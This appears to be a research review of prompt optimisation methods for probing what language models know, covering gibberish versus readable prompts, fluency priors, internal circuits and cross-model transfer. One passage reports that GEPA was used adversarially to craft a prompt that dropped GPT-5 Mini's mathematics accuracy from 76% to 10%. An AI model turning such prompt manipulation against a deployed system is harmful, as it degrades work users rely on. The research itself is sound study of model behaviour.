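For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the texts, proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", a sensible paraphrase that matched the original less closely, with a divergence of 16.3.

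In this experiment, the original prompt is readable and has a divergence of zero, the lowest possible, so requiring readability need not reduce accuracy. Adding a fluency penalty still made the results worse. Over 100 prompts, the penalised search came closer to the original than the unpenalised search only 30% of the time. This loss must come from the search failing to find the best readable prompt.

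Later work suggests that some of the gibberish is unnecessary. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined 208 ten-token strings that make Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the strings without changing the output. Many of the remaining tokens could be swapped for hundreds of others, but some acted as keywords with only a few substitutes, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". A search with a fixed number of slots must fill every slot, even if fewer tokens would do. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that optimised prompts also use more tokens that are rare in the training data, perhaps because these have stronger effects on the gradient.

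In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) ran a harder test of whether a search can recover a readable prompt. They told a model to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then tried to work out the instruction from the numbers alone. They proved that, with unlimited data, no other prompt fits the numbers better than the original instruction. The table gives each prompt's average loss on new number sequences and its log perplexity. Lower is better for both.

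| Prompt | Loss on the numbers | Log perplexity | Runs naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | 2.80 | – |
| Empty | 0.523 | – | – |
| GCG | 0.470 | 11.70 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG with fluency penalty | 0.517 | 4.38 | 0 of 20 |
| OPRO (a language model proposes prompts) | 0.551 | 5.29 | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 2.46 | 18 of 20 |

GCG closes 47% of the gap between the empty prompt and the original instruction, but only 5% with the fluency penalty. SALVE closes 76%. It first trains a continuous prompt, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that fit the numbers best. Its prompts are the most fluent in the table, and only the original instruction fits the numbers better. The order of the search matters because SALVE can use gradients freely before it needs any words, whereas the fluency penalty constrains GCG from the first token swap.

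These experiments show that a trade-off between accuracy and readability can be an artefact of the search. But the data in both cases came from a readable prompt, so the results don't show that every effective prompt has a readable equivalent. OptiPrompt's vectors, for example, may have effects that no sentence can reproduce.

### BayesPrompt and the missing prior

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, attribute unreadable prompts to the objective that most methods use. A search for the question q that makes an answer a most probable considers only P(a | q), and nonsense can score well on that. They add a prior, P(q), which is the probability a language model gives to the question itself:

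$$\min_q \; \left[ -\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q) \right].$$

The best question q is the most probable one given the answer. By Bayes' rule, finding it means minimising a loss with a fluency penalty whose weight must be 1.

BayesPrompt samples from the distribution of questions instead of looking for a single best one. It starts with a question from a reverse model, a copy of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned to write a question backwards from its answer. At each step it replaces one or two tokens (60% of the time), inserts one (20%) or deletes one (20%). A language model suggests the new tokens. The method accepts the edited question q′ with probability

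$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi(q')\, Q(q \mid q')}{\pi(q)\, Q(q' \mid q)}\right), \qquad \pi(q) = P(a \mid q)\, P(q),$$

where Q(q′ | q) is the probability of proposing that edit. If an edit is as easy to propose as to reverse, the method always accepts an improvement, and accepts an edit that halves π half the time. Accepting some bad edits lets the search leave a poor region. In practice it accepted about 2% of proposals, and the last question in the chain is the result.

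On 371 question–answer pairs from NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions, BayesPrompt's questions were more fluent than those of GCG and PEZ. They made the answers slightly less probable than the original questions did. A language model judged BayesPrompt's question the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers, but the other methods in that comparison started from random tokens. When GCG with the prior also started from the reverse model's question, it came close to BayesPrompt on fluency and the probability of the answer.

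This weakens the missing-prior explanation. GCG with the prior minimises the same objective, and from a random start it still produces strings such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". The prior favours readable questions, but the search also needs a good starting point.

A prior also has less influence when one prompt must work for many facts, because it enters the loss only once and so has a weight of 1/n in the average over n facts. A five-token gibberish prompt with a perplexity of a million has a log probability of about −69, while a readable one with a perplexity of 13 has about −13. Spread over 800 training facts, the difference of 56 comes to 0.07 per fact. Even a correct prior therefore does not guarantee a readable template, since gibberish would still have the lower loss if it made the right answers about 7% more probable on average, for example 32% instead of 30%.

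BayesPrompt uses the known answer to search for a prompt, so it doesn't itself measure what a model knows. For the answer "Roger Federer", it replaced a question about Wimbledon titles with "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". Getting "Federer" from this prompt shows that a suitable input exists, but the search may have chosen the prompt's details because they led to that name. The model had also been trained further on other NQ-Open questions, so it wasn't frozen in the usual sense. To use the method as a factual probe, an experimenter would have to find one template using known facts and test it on new subjects.

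### Prompts rewritten by a language model

Many recent optimisers avoid gibberish by having a language model write every candidate. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a prompt on a few training tasks and shows another model the outputs, the scores and any error messages. That model proposes a revised instruction, which joins the pool of candidates if it does better on the same tasks. The next revision starts from a prompt that is the best so far on at least one task, so a useful idea can survive even if the prompt containing it has a poor average score.

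Readable prompts can do better than some forms of weight training. On six benchmarks, including mathematics and questions that require several documents, GEPA, which optimises readable prompts, raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9%. GRPO, which trains the model's weights by reinforcement learning, reached 48.9% with several times as many trial runs. On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0% to 65.2%.

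GEPA's main comparisons leave out continuous prompts, so they don't show whether GEPA's prompts do better. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that continuous prompts usually trail LoRA, the lightweight form of weight training used for GRPO in GEPA's experiments. That makes a win for GEPA plausible, but the tasks and training methods differ too much to combine the two results. GEPA's tasks also leave more room for useful instructions than a factual probe would, because a prompt can explain how to look for a missing document, while a question about where somebody was born needs little explanation.

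Readers may not be able to predict a prompt's effect even when its wording is fluent. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt kept the task but added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

### Training information in readable prompts

A long readable prompt can carry as much information as a continuous one. A readable prompt with a perplexity of 13 carries log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits per token, compared with about 15 for a token chosen freely from BERT's vocabulary. Five tokens at that perplexity hold less than 20 bits, hardly enough to specify one favoured answer. But about 680 would hold 2,500 bits, the rough estimate for OptiPrompt's five vectors, and rewritten prompts can run to hundreds of words.

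Some of this information comes from individual training cases. GEPA's prompt for finding documents contains general advice but also the example query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". *TextReg* (2026) describes how repeated rewriting makes prompts longer, fills them with rules for special cases, and makes them less reliable on new kinds of input. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), a language model wrote prompts according to guidelines that an optimiser kept revising. Without a constraint, the revised guidelines came to produce prompts containing the reference answer, sometimes word for word.

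*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) tells its optimiser never to put test inputs or expected answers into a prompt, and to write general rules instead. This isn't strict enough for a factual probe. "If unsure, answer French" is a general rule that names no training subject, yet it would lead a model to answer most of LAMA's native-language questions correctly. A reader could at least spot this rule, but couldn't tell from looking at a vector that it had the same effect.

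Zhong's group made what is still the closest to a direct comparison for facts, using BERT-base. LPAQA's best single prompts, which are readable, trailed OptiPrompt's vectors by 14.5 points on all facts and by 7.4 on the hard ones. They trailed AutoPrompt's strings by 8.1 points on all facts but by only 1.1 on the hard ones, so replacing readable text with unreadable strings gained little there. These gaps may overstate how much accuracy readability loses, because LPAQA chose among only a few dozen paraphrases per relation, far fewer than researchers could now generate and test with a modern language model.

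## Do readable and optimised prompts work the same way inside a model?

A model can give the same answer to a readable prompt and an unreadable one, but it may compute that answer differently. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) looked for such differences in OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, text-continuing models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

They used LAMA's facts and three kinds of prompt. The human prompts came from an extended version of ParaRel. For the other two kinds, they ran AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt ten times per relation from different random starts, with five tokens for each AutoPrompt prompt and five vectors for each OptiPrompt prompt.

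| Measure | Model | Human | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | OPT-350m | 29.5% | 43.4% | 54.9% |
| | OPT-1.3b | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | OPT-350m | 600 | 40,900 | – |
| | OPT-1.3b | 400 | 30,300 | – |
| Attention weights needed to reach 90% | OPT-350m | 34.4% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| | OPT-1.3b | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| Output entropy | OPT-350m | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
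| | OPT-1.3b | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

These accuracies aren't comparable with the earlier results for BERT, because Kervadec and colleagues kept only relations for which every kind of prompt had at least one template above 10% accuracy. That left 21 of the 41 relations for the smaller model and 24 for the larger. The filter makes sense for comparing prompts that work, but it removes the relations where only a trained prompt succeeds, which are the ones where a trained prompt is most likely to work differently from a sentence.

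The attention measure is the smallest share of the attention weights that adds up to 90% of the total attention. With ten tokens, the share is 90% if the model spreads its attention evenly and 10% if it attends to only one. In the smaller model, attention is more concentrated with optimised prompts than with readable ones, but this difference nearly disappears in the larger model.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers:

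$$H = -\sum_{w \in V} P(w) \log P(w).$$

The entropy of a model's prediction is zero if one word gets all the probability. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the low entropy of predictions from optimised prompts is a sign of better calibration, meaning that the model is confident when it is right. But a prompt that makes the model give the same common answer for every subject also produces low entropy. One of their AutoPrompt strings for continents is "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which contains "Antarctica", LAMA's most common answer for that relation.

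### How much the active units overlap

Besides attention, each layer of the network has a feed-forward step, which processes every position separately:

$$u = f(xK^{\top} + b_K), \qquad \text{FF}(x) = uV + b_V.$$

Here x is the vector at a position, f is a simple nonlinear function, and K, V and the b's are weights. Each number in u is a unit. Earlier research found that such units work somewhat like memory slots, each responding to certain patterns in the input and making certain words more likely in the output.

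Kervadec and colleagues counted a unit as active for a template if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the relation's subjects. If A_t is the set of units active for template t, the overlap between two templates, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

$$\text{overlap}(t, t') = 100 \times \frac{|A_t \cap A_{t'}|}{|A_t \cup A_{t'}|}.$$

Average overlaps ranged from 33 to 66 for two templates of the same kind, and from 13 to 26 for templates of different kinds. If both templates activate equally many units, an overlap of 13 means they share 23% of those units, and an overlap of 66 means they share 80%. Human and continuous prompts differed most. Overlaps between kinds tended to be higher in the larger model, so the difference between kinds may shrink as models get larger.

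The low figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many units each template activates. If every template activated a random 20% of the units, two templates would overlap by about 11%. If every template activated a random 40%, they would overlap by 25%. Kervadec and colleagues don't report this baseline.

Two prompts can also perform the same task while activating different units. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), Su, Wang and colleagues trained continuous prompts for the same task from different random starts. In the last three layers of RoBERTa-large, the prompts' active units had a cosine similarity of only 39%, compared with 21% for prompts trained on different tasks. Su and colleagues suspect that large models contain redundant units that can substitute for one another.

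Many active units may also be irrelevant to the task. Su's group found that the overlap between two prompts' active units helps predict whether a prompt trained for one task will work on another. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) reports that the correlation between overlap and transfer rises from 0.53 to 0.71 when the overlap is measured only on units that matter for the task.

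In the OPT experiments, overlap predicted agreement between answers only for prompts of the same kind. In the smaller model, the correlation between overlap and agreement was 0.66 among human prompts, but 0.01 between human prompts and AutoPrompt strings. Overlap between prompts of different kinds may vary too little to reveal a link, but a more natural explanation is that it mostly reflects the form of the input rather than the source of the answer.

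### Do only readable prompts use a linguistic circuit?

Kervadec and colleagues also looked for units typical of each kind of prompt. They counted a unit as typical if it was among the 20% most often active for that kind and the 20% least often active for the other two, and if it strongly influenced the output. In OPT-350m, they found 14 such units for human prompts, 4 for AutoPrompt and 58 for OptiPrompt.

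They then listed the vocabulary items that activated each unit most strongly in Wikipedia text. For the human prompts, these were mostly ordinary words such as "why", "noticed" and "really". For AutoPrompt, many were programming terms such as "iterator", and for OptiPrompt, nearly all were punctuation, code fragments and symbols. They tentatively suggest that only natural language activates a linguistic circuit.

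The evidence for this is weak. The selection rule excludes any unit that all three kinds of prompt activate, so it would miss a shared linguistic circuit even if one existed. Four units are also a very small sample for characterising AutoPrompt. In OPT-1.3b, AutoPrompt's typical units respond to more ordinary words, including "appalling" and "extreme". And a unit that responds to punctuation in Wikipedia may do something else when a trained vector activates it. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how these units help the model reach the right answer.

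Later work from the same laboratory found that unreadable strings and ordinary text have more in common than this suggests. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same tests on unreadable strings and Wikipedia passages. They could delete an average of 61% of a passage's tokens without changing how Pythia-6.9B continued it. With both kinds of prompt, the last token mattered most, and shuffling the tokens almost always ruined the continuation. These tests measure only outputs, so they can't rule out different internal processes. But they weaken the case for a special pathway, because the oddities of unreadable prompts also occur with natural ones.

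### What a causal experiment would have to show

Even if two prompts activate entirely different units, the model may still be using the same stored fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained models on artificial facts and tested them on 300 of these with a list-style request. When every fact appeared in training as a statement, the models got none of the 300 right. When 20% of the facts, none of them from the test set, appeared as other kinds of request, accuracy rose to 74%, although the test facts still appeared only as statements. The requests contained no information about the test facts, so training on them must have taught the models how to retrieve what they had learned from the statements.

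OPT, like other models that continue text, processes each token using only that token and the ones to its left. AutoPrompt, OptiPrompt and many handwritten templates put the subject first, so the network's computation at the position of Dante's name is identical for all of them. The processing can differ only at later tokens, for example in how the model selects the birthplace from what it has computed about Dante.

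Activation patching could show whether these later steps use the same parts of the network. An experimenter copies the output of one component, such as a group of feed-forward units, from one run of the model into another and measures how the answer changes. Suppose a model correctly gives Florence as Dante's birthplace and London as John Donne's, both with a readable prompt and with a trained one. The experimenter runs prompt A on Dante, saves the output c_A(Dante) of component c, and inserts it into a run of prompt B on Donne:

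$$\Delta_c(A \to B) = P(\text{Florence} \mid \text{Donne}, B;\; c \leftarrow c_A(\text{Dante})) - P(\text{Florence} \mid \text{Donne}, B).$$

When A and B are the same prompt, a large effect means the component carries information about the birthplace. When they differ, it means the component's output works under both prompts. The two prompts retrieve the fact in the same way if the same components matter for both and exchanging their outputs between prompts works about as well as copying them within one prompt. They retrieve it differently if the trained prompt's answer depends on components that have no effect under the readable one.

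Copying the vectors at the subject's name would be uninformative, because it would in effect replace Donne with Dante. The experimenter should also switch components off to see which ones each prompt needs. The facts tested should be ones that the trained prompt is unlikely to have supplied itself, because otherwise the experiment might trace how the model makes a guess. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results depend on the choice of prompts, the size of the components and the measure of success, so one successful exchange would not be conclusive.

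### Circuits shared by readable prompts

No one seems to have done this experiment with AutoPrompt's or OptiPrompt's factual prompts. The closest causal studies compare readable prompts with one another.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" with lists of solved examples. They studied attention heads, the parallel parts of each attention step. They averaged each head's output over prompts that worked, inserted this average into a run with an uninformative prompt, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

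They then added up the average outputs of the 20 most effective heads and inserted the sum into the model while it answered without instructions or examples. The sum from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so these heads carry information about the task. But instructions and examples shared only 7 of their top 20 heads in the three-billion-parameter Llama models, and 4 in the eight-billion-parameter ones. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one on average. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use partly overlapping mechanisms.

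*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) puts more emphasis on what instructions and examples have in common. It identifies a group of attention heads that the model uses for both kinds of prompt and that produce the same outputs for the same task. The two studies select heads differently, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. For a given task, a model can use some heads with both kinds of prompt and others with only one.

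Models process prompts more similarly when they differ only in wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits, the components and connections most responsible for an answer, in models that rate texts. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for an instruction and its paraphrase shared 75% of their connections, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits traced from two halves of the same data and less than 5% for random circuits. *Query Circuits* (2025) allowed 500 connections per circuit and found 66 that appeared in every circuit for the paraphrases of one sentence.

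Two readable prompts can share most of a circuit or only a few of their most important heads. So if a model used different components for AutoPrompt's strings than for an English sentence, that would not by itself show that it handles the strings as something other than language. A fair comparison would include several styles of readable prompt and report both baselines from the judge study.

### Searched prompts in other models

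Trying a prompt on a second model is much easier but gives less direct evidence about how the prompt works. A prompt that exploits a quirk of one network's weights should fail on other models, while one that expresses the relation in English should still work.

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested AutoPrompt's prompts on 15 models. They kept only LAMA facts whose answers are in every model's vocabulary. They also tried a version of AutoPrompt that uses BERT-base to generate candidate tokens and T5-large to select from them.

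| Model tested | Handwritten | AutoPrompt from BERT-base | AutoPrompt from BERT-base and T5-large | AutoPrompt from the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8% | 50.1% | 41.1% | 50.1% |
| BERT-large | 35.8% | 47.0% | 40.5% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6% | 37.8% | 38.6% | 44.1% |
| T5-large | 28.2% | 32.3% | 44.5% | 42.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0% | 18.3% | 19.7% | 15.4% |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 7.2% | 4.7% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
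| Average of all 15 | 22.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 32.6% |

Strings trained on BERT-base average 25.2% on the 14 other models, compared with 21.1% for the handwritten templates. The strings lose much of their advantage but still do slightly better than the templates, so they can't depend entirely on quirks of BERT-base. Melamed and colleagues likewise report that their unreadable equivalents of ordinary prompts transfer between models.

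Some of the strings clearly express part of the relation. For the location of an organisation, AutoPrompt found "[X] contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in [MASK]", and for manufacturers "[X] isn altitudes binary marketed by [MASK]". In both, the meaningful words are at the end. Deleting the last token from the BERT-base strings hurt performance far more than deleting any other single token.

But a string can also transfer because it favours a common answer. "Consecrated", for example, probably makes "bishop" more likely in any model trained on English. Always giving the most common answer would score 26.9% on these facts, more than the strings' average on other models. Transfer is therefore evidence that a prompt uses associations found in more than one model, but the prompt may be associated with a common answer rather than with the relation.

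A prompt's failure to transfer to a second model is ambiguous too. Different models split a string like "slalomgraphers" into different tokens, so the second model may not receive the same prompt. GPT-2 also does badly with the handwritten templates, which express the relation in plain English, so the second model's score with an optimised prompt needs to be compared with its score with a readable one.

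Using two models in the search helps only with the right pair. Strings trained with BERT-base and T5-large have the best average, and on T5-large they beat strings trained on T5-large alone. When T5-large produces the shortlist and GPT-2 medium is used to choose from it, the average is only 16.0%. Compared with strings trained on BERT-base alone, the more transferable strings contain more real English words (86% instead of 82%) but are less similar in meaning to the handwritten templates.

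### Reordered and deleted tokens

When the researchers shuffled the tokens in the BERT-base strings, accuracy on BERT-base fell from 50.1% to 11.5%, which suggests that a searched prompt is more than a collection of hints about a topic. The strings from BERT-base and T5-large kept 28% of their accuracy, slightly more than the 23% kept by the BERT-base strings. Shuffling also breaks up words and short phrases such as "marketed by", so these drops don't show that the model processes the strings as sentences.

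*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* compared searched and handwritten prompts for RoBERTa-large on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On CB, a small dataset for this task, shuffling a ten-token AutoPrompt string lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling a handwritten prompt lowered it only from 95.1% to 92.7%. Deleting the last seven tokens of the AutoPrompt string lowered accuracy to 51.3%.

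The researchers had also trained the model's weights to use the handwritten prompts, which may be why those prompts seem more robust in this comparison. Deleting all three tokens of the handwritten prompt still left 94.6% accuracy, so accuracy hardly depended on the prompt any more. On MNLI, a larger dataset, AutoPrompt scored only 37.7%, little better than guessing among three answers, so shuffling could not lower its score much. These results suggest that AutoPrompt strings are fragile, but they don't show how readable and searched prompts compare at retrieving facts from a frozen model.

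### Moving continuous prompts between models

Continuous prompts almost never work when copied directly into an unrelated model. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (Wu, Wu and Mou, 2023) trained OptiPrompt vectors on BERT-base and fed them to RoBERTa-base, whose vectors have the same length. Accuracy on LAMA was 0.1%.

The vectors may still express the relation, since even BERT's vector for "born" would be meaningless in RoBERTa. Direct copying works much better when two models have related embeddings. Rakotonirina and colleagues moved continuous prompts from RoBERTa-base to DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model whose embeddings started out as copies of RoBERTa's. The prompts scored 39.9%, not far below the 45.3% for prompts trained on DistilRoBERTa itself.

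For unrelated models, Wu and colleagues describe each trained vector by its similarity to tokens that both models have in their vocabularies:

$$r(v) = \left(\cos(v, a_1), \dots, \cos(v, a_k)\right),$$

where a_1 to a_k are the embeddings of 8,192 shared tokens. They then search the second model for a vector with a similar pattern of similarities to its own embeddings of those tokens. The search uses no facts.

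| Trained on | Tested on | Transferred prompt | Handwritten | Prompt trained on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 31.3% | 30.6% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | ALBERT-base | 26.1% | 18.6% | 43.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | GPT-2 (smallest) | 14.1% | 4.7% | 31.6% |
| BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | 17.7% | 20.5% | 46.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 3.8% | 30.6% | 50.6% |

Some transferred prompts match or beat handwritten templates, so trained vectors can carry information that another model can use. But transferred prompts still perform far worse than prompts trained on the second model. Prompts from larger models transfer worst. Wu and colleagues suggest that in a large model, many different vectors can have the same effect, so training is more likely to find ones that depend on that model's peculiarities.

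As with searched strings, the prompts may transfer only a bias towards a common answer. A vector that makes RoBERTa predict "jazz" may work because it is similar to musical words, and a vector with the same similarities could have the same effect in BERT. To find out whether the relation itself transfers, researchers would have to test the prompts on facts whose answers are hard to guess.

Su and colleagues instead trained a small network, a projector, to convert prompts for RoBERTa-large into prompts for T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. Although they trained the projector on laptop reviews, a film-review prompt it converted scored 89.3% on SST-2. A converted prompt for MNLI scored 32.4%, about the same as a random prompt. It's unclear how much the original prompt contributed to the film-review score, because the projector was trained on labelled reviews and might turn almost any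 input into a prompt for judging sentiment. Feeding it random vectors would test this.

Wu and colleagues' method avoids that problem because it requires no training on the task, but its failures are still hard to interpret because the search for matching vectors may lose information from the original prompt. A useful control would take the embeddings of a readable template, add small random changes so that they no longer match any token exactly, and transfer them in the same way. If the readable template also stopped working, a trained prompt's failure would be better evidence about the transfer method than about whether the prompt expresses the relation.

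## What can be concluded from each kind of probe?

A right or wrong answer to a single prompt can't settle whether a language model encodes a fact, can recall it, and knows it robustly. Suppose a model correctly completes a Wikipedia passage about Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It also answers correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but names another band when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. This model encodes the fact, since it can produce it in at least one suitable context, and it can recall the fact in answer to an ordinary question. But it doesn't know the fact robustly, because it fails on another ordinary question about it.

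### Encoding, recall and robust knowledge

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built separate tests for encoding and for robust knowledge. For each question q, they sampled eight answers from a model and had another language model grade them. The score for the question is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where c_q is the number of correct answers and i_q the number of incorrect ones. A model passes if its score is above 0.5. It encodes a fact f if it passes at least one of a set of encoding tasks E_f, and it knows the fact if it passes every one of a set of ordinary questions Q_f:

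$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

The encoding tasks imitate the training text in which the fact probably appeared. In one, the model continues a Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words long, that stops just before the object. In the other, a question about the fact replaces the passage's last sentence. The four ordinary questions come without the passage. Two ask for the object, and the two reverse questions ask for the subject.

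Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and collected more than four million answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% in every ordinary question when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. (This range is from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives 26% to 34%.) With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Smaller models more often had not encoded the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

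Recall failures were most common for obscure facts and reverse questions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models had apparently learned the link in both directions.

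The definitions create some of the gap between encoding and knowledge, because testing more contexts makes a fact more likely to count as encoded, while asking more questions makes it less likely to count as known. A model with an independent 93% chance of answering each of four questions correctly would know only 75% of the facts. However, this can't be the main reason for GPT-5's failures, since GPT-5 missed 26% of encoded facts on reverse questions alone.

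A more serious worry is that 100 words of context might let a model work out the answer. To limit inference, Calderon and colleagues used a language model to discard passages with guessable endings and measured encoding with thinking disabled. Running the same test on events after the model's training would be a further control. If the model often completed those passages correctly, the encoding score would be too high.

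### A right answer to an ordinary question

If a model correctly answers a readable question that nobody has tuned, it can recall the fact in that wording, unless it guessed. The risk of a guess depends on the relation. Suppose a model has encoded a share e of the facts, and gives the right answer with probability h if it has encoded the fact and with probability b if it hasn't. After a right answer, the probability that it has encoded the fact is

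$$P(\text{encoded} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{e\,h}{e\,h + (1-e)\,b}.$$

With e = 50% and h = 90%, the result is 98% for birthplaces that the model would guess correctly 2% of the time (b = 2%). The result is only 60% for native languages, where always guessing "French" is right 60% of the time (b = 60%). One way to estimate b is to ask the same question about invented people.

A correct answer to one phrasing of a question is little evidence that the model would answer other phrasings correctly. In Calderon's study, the style of phrasing had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. But those tests compared overall distributions of scores, so their results are compatible with Faghih and colleagues' earlier finding that rewording leaves average accuracy almost unchanged but changes the results for many individual questions.

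The preceding conversation can affect whether a model answers correctly, even when it has already answered two wordings of the question correctly. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected facts that a model got right when asked the original question and a paraphrase. They then contradicted the model for up to four turns until it accepted a false answer. Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the whole conversation still in its input. It answered 42 correctly when the researchers kept only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, although the final question was the same. The facts were still available to the model, but the argument had made them much harder to elicit. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically reliable, so the size of this effect varies between models.

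### A wrong answer to an ordinary question

A wrong answer shows that the model failed to recall the fact when prompted with that wording. How likely the fact is to be missing from the model depends on how many facts the model has encoded. Suppose a model has encoded 960 of 1,000 facts, recalls 75% of these, and correctly guesses 2% of the rest. It will give wrong answers about 240 facts it has encoded and 39 it has not, so 86% of its errors are recall failures. If it had encoded 150 facts, roughly the share for the smallest Gemma 3 model, recall failures would make up 4% of its errors at the same rates of recall and guessing.

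The simplest control is to rephrase the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used 30 paraphrases per question, combined with different instructions and sampling settings. If any combination produced the right answer, they classed the knowledge as accessible. About ten paraphrases were enough to give nearly the same labels as all 30 (agreement was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Adding wordings can move a fact from "inaccessible" to "accessible" but never back, so the share of facts that fail in every wording tried is an upper bound on the share that is inaccessible.

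Repeated questioning also gives a model more chances to guess. If it had an independent 5% chance of guessing right with each wording, it would succeed at least once on 40% of the facts after ten wordings, and on 79% after 30. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't make the right answer more probable on average than the original question did, which rules out systematic hints in the wording but not lucky guesses. Requiring several successes, or comparing how often the model gives the right answer with how often it gives equally plausible wrong ones, would better protect against luck.

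A model may also fail because answering a question takes more than the knowledge being tested. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives the example of "The keys to the cabinet", which needs a plural verb. To test whether a model has learned this, an experimenter can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Asking the model which word should come next also tests whether it can understand the question and report its own prediction.

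Hu and Levy compared direct probability measurements with questions put to the model, using six models and tasks about word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Direct measurements generally did as well as questions or better, and the two methods agreed less as the questions moved further from plain word prediction. So failure on a question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The study didn't test stored facts, but the same argument applies to them. LAMA's templates measure the probability of the answer directly, while the result of a chat question also depends on how the model handles instructions. Companies often don't provide the probabilities needed for the direct test. For example, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain them for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

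Multiple-choice questions don't require a model to produce the answer, but they make guessing easier. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the words. When models failed to produce a word 21 times in a row, they could usually still pick it from four options. But when the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition well, models chose the replacement 28% to 41% of the time. So picking the right word doesn't prove that a model had stored it.

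As a stronger test, Xia and colleagues supplied the first letter of the target word. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of "unilateralism", then produced the right word in all 20 attempts when told it began with "u". Across six models, the correct first letter raised success in English by 50 percentage points compared with another 20 attempts without it, while a wrong letter lowered success. The letter also narrows the search, so they can't tell whether a model retrieved the word or searched for any word that fit both the letter and the definition. A similar test for facts would need the same controls: another attempt without the hint, a wrong letter, and plausible wrong answers that begin with the correct letter.

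### A right answer to an optimised prompt

A prompt can get a model to give almost any answer, if only by containing it. A single correct answer therefore proves that the model has encoded a fact only if the prompt doesn't supply that fact. Training a prompt on example facts can raise b, which in the formula above is the chance of a correct answer about a fact the model hasn't encoded.

Two of Zhong and colleagues' examples show that some correct answers are better evidence of stored facts than others. LAMA records that Dude Harlino was an actor. OptiPrompt gets "actor" from BERT where the handwritten template gets "lawyer", but a simple classifier trained only on other people's names and occupations also predicts "actor", so OptiPrompt's success is weak evidence that BERT had stored anything about Harlino. For William Lyon Mackenzie King's workplace, the classifier predicts "London", while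 OptiPrompt gets the correct answer, "Ottawa". That is better evidence of a stored fact, although a more sophisticated classifier might also have predicted "Ottawa" from the training data.

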